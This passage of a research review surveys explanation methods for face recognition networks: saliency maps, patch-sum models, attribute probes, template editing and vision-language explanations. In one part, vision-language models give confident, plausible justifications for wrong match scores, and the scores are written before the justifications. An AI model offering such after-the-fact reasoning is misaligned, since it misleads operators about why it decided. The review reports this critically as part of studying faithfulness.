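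Williford and colleagues tested two methods of their own, DISE and Subtree EBP, against three earlier ones. DISE is a form of RISE in which each mask covers two small spots, mainly around the eyes and nose. It gives more weight to masks that move the probe away from the mate and towards the nonmate. Subtree EBP finds the network units that most affect this comparison and traces their activity back to the pixels.

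| Method, ResNet-101 | Identity switched, 1% false alarms | Identity switched, 5% false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| DISE | 44% | 82% |
| Subtree EBP | 27% | 79% |
| Three earlier methods | 13–17% | 45–63% |

Even the best map failed in more than half of the cases under the strict limit. The methods also differed by facial region. For eyebrows, DISE succeeded 72% of the time at a 1% false alarm rate, while Subtree EBP succeeded 7% of the time. Williford and colleagues explain that the network doesn't represent eyebrows separately from eyes, so a method that works through its internal units can't separate them. DISE avoids this problem because it covers the pixels directly. On a shallower network, Subtree EBP did slightly better than DISE.

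The game tests explanations of why the network scores one person above a near-double, which is a narrower question than why two photographs match at all. Lu and Ebrahimi object that a verification system compares each pair's similarity with a threshold independently, and that the region most similar to the mate need not be the one least similar to the nonmate. Their objection holds for verification, but in a search through a gallery of faces, it is sensible to ask why one candidate ranked above another. Lu and colleagues also complain about the effort of repainting thousands of images. Neither they nor Zhang and Günther ran the game on CorrRISE or FAME, although the results would be more informative than another small difference in deletion scores.

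### Is a "dissimilar region" well defined?

In the inpainting game, a dissimilar region has a clear meaning because the mate and nonmate images are the same everywhere else. The idea of a dissimilar region also makes sense when two images show the same person with and without a scarf. For such a pair, FAME's similarity map highlighted the eyes and forehead, and its dissimilarity map highlighted the covered mouth.

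Two different people, however, may differ all over their faces, so we need a reference point to say that some parts differ more than others. In the three-number example, the second dimension's product of 2/9 supports the match when compared with zero. But if the second embedding had been identical to the first, the products would have been 4/9, 4/9 and 1/9. Compared with this perfect match, the second dimension falls short by 2/9 and the third by 3/9, which together explain why the similarity is 4/9 instead of 1. Whether the second dimension is evidence of similarity or dissimilarity therefore depends on the reference point, much as the credit in Integrated Gradients depends on the baseline.

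The methods use different reference points, which are usually not stated. CorrRISE tests what happens when black squares hide part of a face, FGGB compares each product with a threshold, and FAME looks for the pixels whose change would make the faces more alike. Their results can differ even if each method works perfectly. Zhang and Günther doubt that dissimilar regions always make sense, and they show maps of them only for reference.

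They also criticise CorrRISE for marking the background as dissimilar, arguing that the background should not influence the embedding. Whether this is an error depends on whether the network uses the background. If hiding a hat or a curtain raises the similarity, a faithful map should show it. Replacing the curtain in the photograph would show whether the curtain affects the similarity.

### Scores that are sums over patches

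Another option is to build a network whose score already divides into parts. Ozturk, Bhatta and colleagues (2025), in *Restricted Receptive Fields for Face Verification*, do this with RRFNet, which processes small patches of the face separately and averages their embeddings. It applies the idea behind BagNet to pairs of faces. The similarity is then

s = Σᵢ Σⱼ (aᵢ · bⱼ) / (‖Σ aᵢ‖ × ‖Σ bⱼ‖)

where aᵢ is the embedding of patch i in the first face and bⱼ is that of patch j in the second. Every patch in one face meets every patch in the other. With 33 patches of 28×28 pixels per face, the score is a sum of 1,089 terms.

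Suppose each face has only an eye patch and a mouth patch. The first face's eye patch has products of 0.8 and 0.1 with the second face's eyes and mouth, and its mouth patch has products of 0.2 and −0.1. If the denominator is 2, the similarity is 0.5, of which the eye patch contributes 0.45 and the mouth patch 0.05. The contributions add up exactly to the similarity, with no baseline or masking. However, they don't exactly predict the effect of changing the mouth, because the denominator would change too.

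This design didn't reduce accuracy. Across seven test sets, the best version with 56×56 patches averaged 95.69% and the best with 28×28 patches averaged 95.20%, compared with 95.09% for a standard network trained on the same data. Training took 81 hours with the 28×28 patches and 17 hours for the standard network. The result weakens the common assumption that making a network's decisions easier to follow makes it less accurate, and it supports Rudin's advice to build such models where the stakes are high.

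Ozturk and colleagues report better deletion and insertion scores for RRFNet than for xFace on the standard network. On LFW, RRFNet with small patches scored 0.199 for deletion and 0.822 for insertion, while xFace scored 0.282 and 0.787. But the maps explain different networks, and Lu and colleagues warn against comparing such scores across models. A network that learned from separate patches may simply be less affected by missing parts of a face.

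The sum is also harder to read than a heatmap suggests. When both photos showed the same person, a patch's closest match in the other photo was at the same position in only 46% of cases on LFW and 20% for frontal and profile pairs. This is reasonable when the head turns, because the nose moves within the picture. But a heatmap drawn on one face doesn't show which part of the other face each patch matched, so a user would need to see the pairs of patches.

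## What facial attributes do face recognition models encode, and do they use them?

A heatmap that marks the eyes in a face match does not show whether the match depended on their shape, on glasses or on make-up. To find out what a network represents, researchers look for named attributes in its embeddings. Ideally, an embedding would contain only what distinguishes one person from another, and nothing that a person can change between photographs. But Kim, Jain and Liu (2025), in *50 Years of Automated Face Recognition*, note that current networks combine all visible cues, including scars, expression and age, into a single list of numbers. This makes it hard to tell which attributes contributed to a match.

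### Predicting attributes from a template

Terhörst, Fährmann and colleagues (2020), in *Beyond Identity*, tried to predict 113 attributes from the embeddings of two face recognition networks, FaceNet and ArcFace. Forty of the attributes came from CelebA and 73 from LFW, and those in both datasets, such as gender and eyeglasses, are counted twice. No person appeared in both the training and the test photographs.

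They measure balanced accuracy, the average of accuracy on photographs with the attribute and accuracy on those without it. In LFW, only 47 of 2,000 test photographs showed a bald person. A probe that always predicted "not bald" would be right 98% of the time, but its balanced accuracy would be 50%.

An attribute counts as easily predictable if balanced accuracy exceeds 90% on all test photographs, and as predictable if it exceeds 90% only on the half of the predictions that the probe is most confident about. To measure confidence, Terhörst and colleagues run the probe 100 times with different units switched off at random. The confidence score is half the average probability minus half the average difference between runs. That average includes each run's zero difference from itself, so two runs with probabilities of 0.9 and 0.7 give 0.35, while two runs that agree on 0.8 give 0.40.

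| CelebA attribute | FaceNet, all | ArcFace, all | FaceNet, confident half | ArcFace, confident half | Class |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Male | 98.9% | 98.4% | 99.9% | 99.9% | Easily predictable |
| Eyeglasses | 97.3% | 90.6% | 99.8% | 98.7% | Easily predictable |
| Lipstick | 92.8% | 91.4% | 99.4% | 98.7% | Easily predictable |
| Heavy make-up | 90.1% | 88.7% | 99.2% | 98.5% | Easily predictable |
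| Necktie | 83.7% | 82.1% | 98.5% | 98.0% | Predictable |
| Pointy nose | 71.7% | 69.3% | 83.1% | 78.9% | Hardly predictable |

Of the 113 attributes, 74 were predictable, 39 of them easily. Hairstyle, hair colour, beards and accessories were among the easiest to predict, although recognition should not depend on them. Face shape and the nose, which seem more useful for telling people apart, were generally harder.

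The total of 74 favors the networks' critics, because each attribute was classified using whichever network gave the better result. On LFW, nearly all the easily predictable attributes passed 90% only with FaceNet. The probe was a neural network with several layers, so its success shows that the embedding contains the information, but not that an attribute has its own direction there, as a CAV assumes.

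Correlated attributes can raise the score too. In CelebA, nearly everyone who wears lipstick is a woman. Suppose a test set has 100 men and 100 women, and 80 of the women wear lipstick. A probe that predicts "lipstick" for every woman correctly classifies all 80 wearers and 100 of the 120 non-wearers, for a balanced accuracy of 92%. Lipstick would then count as easily predictable even if the embedding encoded only gender.

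The LFW labels are a further weakness because another classifier produced them. Terhörst and colleagues checked photographs by hand to choose cut-offs for each attribute, and discarded the 51.7% of labels that fell between them. This made the remaining labels more reliable, but probably also made the test easier by removing doubtful cases such as faint beards.

A probe can fail to predict an attribute that the embeddings encode, for example because it had too little training data. With ArcFace embeddings, the probe predicted gender with 98.4% accuracy on CelebA but only 83.9% on LFW. The same network produced both sets of embeddings, so the gap is probably because LFW has about 13,000 photographs and CelebA has more than 200,000.

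### Expressivity

Accuracy cannot compare an attribute such as gender with one such as age, which has no fixed set of answers. Dhar, Bansal and colleagues (2019), in *How are attributes expressed in face DCNNs?*, therefore measure expressivity, an estimate of the mutual information between a layer's activations and an attribute. Mutual information is how much knowing one variable reduces uncertainty about the other. The estimate is the largest value that a second network, T, can reach for

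average of T(f, a) over true pairs − log(average of e^T(f, a′) over shuffled pairs)

where f holds the activations for a face, a is that face's attribute value, and a′ is a value drawn at random from the dataset. T learns to give high numbers to true pairs and low numbers to shuffled ones. If the activations carry no information about the attribute, it cannot tell the pairs apart and the result is zero. In theory the result is a lower bound, because a better T might find more.

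Dhar and colleagues applied this to two networks trained only to recognise identities. In the early layers, yaw (how far the head turns to the side), sex and age had high expressivity, and identity had the lowest. The expressivity of identity rose steeply just before the embedding, where yaw and sex reached their minimum. During training, the expressivity of yaw, sex and age in the final layer peaked within the first 25,000 to 40,000 steps and then fell, fastest for yaw and slowest for age.

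The table gives the results for yaw in one of the networks, with the error of a simple linear prediction for comparison.

| Layer | Expressivity of yaw | Linear prediction error |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier convolutional layer | 1.36 | 11.42° |
| Later convolutional layer | 1.48 | 8.64° |
| Final pooling layer | 1.23 | 11.57° |
| Embedding | 0.59 | 11.65° |

Expressivity halves from the final pooling layer to the embedding, but the linear error hardly changes. The two measures agree on the best and worst layers, but the size of a drop in expressivity is a poor guide to how much harder the attribute is to predict. The comparison across layers is also uneven, because Dhar and colleagues used only a random sample of the channels in the convolutional layers, such as 11 of 1,024 in the first row.

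In the embedding, age had the highest expressivity, followed by sex and then yaw. Dhar and colleagues conclude that age matters most for recognising identity and yaw least, but this does not follow, because expressivity measures only how decodable an attribute is. They also give three other reasons for the high value for age. Most people's photographs were taken within a short period, so age partly identifies the person. The age labels came from a network that estimates age from appearance. Age also varies more than the other attributes, so there is more information about it to encode. A two-valued attribute such as sex cannot exceed 0.69 on this scale, however clearly a layer encodes it.

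### When would an attribute change a match?

A verification system compares embeddings by cosine similarity, which depends on the whole embedding. Unlike a classifier, it has no later layers that could discard an attribute, so any attribute that changes the embedding will change some similarities. The attribute changes a verification decision only if it moves a pair's similarity across the threshold.

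Suppose the first two numbers of an embedding represent identity and the third represents glasses. Anna's embedding is (1, 0, 0) without glasses and about (0.98, 0, 0.2) with them. Ben's, with glasses, is about (0, 0.98, 0.2). A linear probe can detect glasses perfectly from the third number. But if Anna wears glasses in one of two photographs, the similarity between them falls only from 1 to 0.98. If Anna and Ben both wear glasses, their similarity rises only from 0 to 0.04. If a similarity above 0.3 counts as a match, neither change affects the decision.

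Unlike glasses, sex rarely changes between two photographs of one person, so a difference in sex is useful evidence that two photographs show different people. If the second number in an embedding represents sex, a man's embedding might be (0.8, 0.6) and a woman's (0.8, −0.6), which gives a similarity of 0.28. Deleting the second number and rescaling would make the two embeddings identical.

Several methods remove attributes from templates. *SCOUT* (Todorov, Rot and colleagues, 2026) describes PFRNet, which separates selected attributes from identity to suppress them. It also describes two successors, Multi-IVE and ASPECD, which handle several attributes or attributes with more than two values. If verification remains accurate after an attribute is removed, the system did not need that attribute, though it may have used it before the removal.

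### Editing templates and photographs

Few studies change an attribute and then measure verification errors. Todorov and colleagues also found little work on finding interpretable features inside face recognition models. The closest earlier example they cite is FaceMINT (2025), which applies sparse autoencoders to face networks but leaves people to interpret most of the features.

Their own method, SCOUT, trains a sparse autoencoder on about 17 million templates. It describes each 512-number template with about 32 of 8,192 possible features. To find a feature for "bald", a model that compares images with text picks the 1,024 photographs that fit the description best and the 1,024 that fit it worst. SCOUT looks for features that are active much more often in the first group. It keeps a feature only if at least 80% of the 10,000 faces that activate it most strongly also count as bald. Each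 feature has a direction d of length one, and an edit adds some of it to the template x:

x′ = (x + αd) / ‖x + αd‖

Todorov and colleagues tested all the directions with α = 1 on four networks, editing one template in each LFW pair. They set the threshold so that 1% of pairs of different people would match. Before the edits, the networks rejected between 0.20% and 0.33% of pairs of the same person. No direction raised this false non-match rate by more than 0.50 percentage points.

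This is a strong edit, since the edited template's similarity to the original is only 0.71 if d is perpendicular to the template. But same-person pairs in LFW are easy and usually score well above the threshold. If the other template had no component along d, a pair with a similarity of 0.7 would fall to about 0.5 and still match at a threshold of 0.3. The result therefore shows that no single feature overturns many easy matches at a lenient threshold. Harder photographs or a stricter threshold could give a different result.

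The test also leaves out false matches. Suppose two strangers' templates have a similarity of 0, and the strangers share a strong attribute that adds the same perpendicular direction d to both templates with α = 1. Their similarity becomes 0.5. An attribute can thus be harmless when it differs between two photographs of one person and still raise the similarity between strangers who share it.

Editing a template tests how templates are compared, but not the network that turns a photograph into a template. Todorov and colleagues compared SCOUT with two methods that edit the photograph. When the methods added eyeglasses, similarity to the original was 0.90 with SCOUT, 0.71 with StyleCLIP and 0.66 with W+ Adapter. The lower values could mean that real glasses change the template more than SCOUT's edit does, but image editors can also alter the rest of the face.

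*CounterFace* (2024) measures false non-match rates for synthetic faces after a single attribute is changed, separately for eight demographic groups. In three sets of results with a false match rate of 1%, blond hair caused no errors in any group, and glasses caused errors in at most 1.33% of pairs. Shoulder-length hair caused no errors for white men, but error rates of 25.33%, 4.00% and 2.67% for Asian men. These percentages imply about 75 pairs per group, so 1.33% is one pair and 25.33% is 19, which is too many to be a stray error. However, a generator trained on few images of long-haired men may have changed their faces as well as their hair.

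Face recognition systems often reject more true matches for women than for men. *Gendered Differences in Face Recognition Accuracy* (2021) investigated this gap by selecting photographs instead of editing them. When it equalised how much of each picture showed the face, which depends partly on hair, women's rejection rate came close to men's and was sometimes lower. Balancing make-up as well lowered women's rates further in one dataset and narrowed the remaining gap in another. Selecting photographs gives weaker evidence than editing them because it also changes which people are compared. Still, the results suggest that much of the gap comes from hair and make-up, even though gender itself is easy to decode.

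### Face parts as concepts

Doh, Mazini Rodrigues and colleagues (2024), in *Bridging Human Concepts and Computer Vision for Explainable Face Verification*, use named parts of the face as concepts. Software divides each photograph into 13 regions, including the background. They estimate how much hiding each region changes the embedding and rank the regions by that change. They then combine the rankings from 200 photographs and keep the top eight regions. The background appears to rank highest for both networks they tested, perhaps because it is large.

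One method explains a model's similarity score for two faces by blacking out the same part in both and measuring how the score changes. A part counts as similar if the score falls and dissimilar if it rises. A second version removes parts one after another to capture their combined effect, and the final map averages the results of both versions.

Because large parts tend to have larger effects, Doh and colleagues divide each change by the part's area in the first photograph and again by its area in the second, which corrects for size twice. If an eye covers 2% of both pictures and a cheek covers 10%, the eye gets 25 times the weight, so a fall in similarity of 0.01 from hiding the eye counts as much as a fall of 0.25 from hiding the cheek.

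As a check, Doh and colleagues pasted a patch from one face onto the other. The similarity rose, and the map usually marked the patched area as similar, though parts outside the patch sometimes changed too. These explanations test the matcher, but they risk masking both faces, which CorrRISE avoids. Like heatmaps, they give only locations.

### Explanations in words

Vision-language models can name properties such as the shape of an eye or its make-up. *VerLM* (Hannan, Bukhari and colleagues, 2026) trains one to explain whether two photographs show the same person. Another vision-language model, Llama 3.2, wrote the explanations used for training. It described each face separately, then received the two descriptions and the correct answer and wrote a justification. In one example, it lists the "level of detail regarding facial hair" as a difference between two pictures of a woman, which is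 a difference between the descriptions rather than the faces.

VerLM receives embeddings from a face recognition network, so its text can depend on them. But its evaluation scores measure only how closely the text resembles Llama's, and Llama had no access to the network's similarity score. The last stage of training also changes the face recognition network, so the text does not explain the original network. Hannan and colleagues leave evaluating faithfulness to future work.

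*Vision Language Model Fusion for Explainable Face Recognition* (Estrada-Real, Alapatt and colleagues, 2026) uses general vision-language models to match faces. Four models each gave 200,000 pairs of LFW images a similarity score between 0 and 1 and a written justification. In the printed example, the score comes first. Because these models generate text in order, the model could not have derived the score from the written justification.

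Wrong answers often came with convincing justifications. For one pair of different people, a model produced a similarity score of 0.92 and a description of nearly identical eyes, noses and mouths. For two photographs of the same person, another model rejected the match, with the justification that one face was male and the other female.

Estrada-Real and colleagues also gave the scores and justifications of two models to a third, which made the final decision. Adding the justifications hardly changed accuracy. The lowest equal error rate went from 1.17% to 1.22% when the third model was not given the photographs, and from 1.08% to 1.06% when it was. For one group photograph, the justifications did help the third model detect that the others had compared the wrong people.

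The researchers judged the explanations by reading them, because there is no reference list of the features a model should mention. Reading can catch invented details, but it cannot show whether the named features affected the score. Neither VerLM nor this work checks its explanations against the matcher's computation. One could do so by editing a photograph. If an explanation mentions matching glasses, removing them from one photograph should lower the similarity score more than changing a feature the explanation omits.

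### Privacy and bias audits

Recognition systems usually store templates in their databases, sometimes without the photographs. Omitting the photographs gives only limited privacy protection, because anyone who obtains the templates can train a probe on them and act only on its confident predictions. Under that condition, 74 attributes passed 90%. Terhörst and colleagues consider extracting such information without consent a violation of privacy. Other models can reconstruct realistic faces from templates, and Todorov and colleagues use two such models to display their edits.

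A privacy audit should therefore train new probes, including multilayer ones, on the templates after any attribute is removed. Removing a stable attribute such as sex may also reduce recognition accuracy, because the attribute helps the model tell people apart.

A bias auditor needs both the false match rate and the false non-match rate for each group, measured at the threshold the system uses. Estrada-Real and colleagues note that evaluations by NIST, the American standards institute, have found demographic differences in both rates. Changing hair, glasses or make-up in otherwise identical photographs can then help find the cause of any differences.

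Written explanations are a risky substitute for these measurements, because an operator who reads that two strangers have nearly identical eyes, noses and mouths may be less likely to question a false match. The European Union's AI Act requires high-risk systems to be transparent enough for operators to interpret their output, and requires human oversight to account for people's tendency to trust machines too much.
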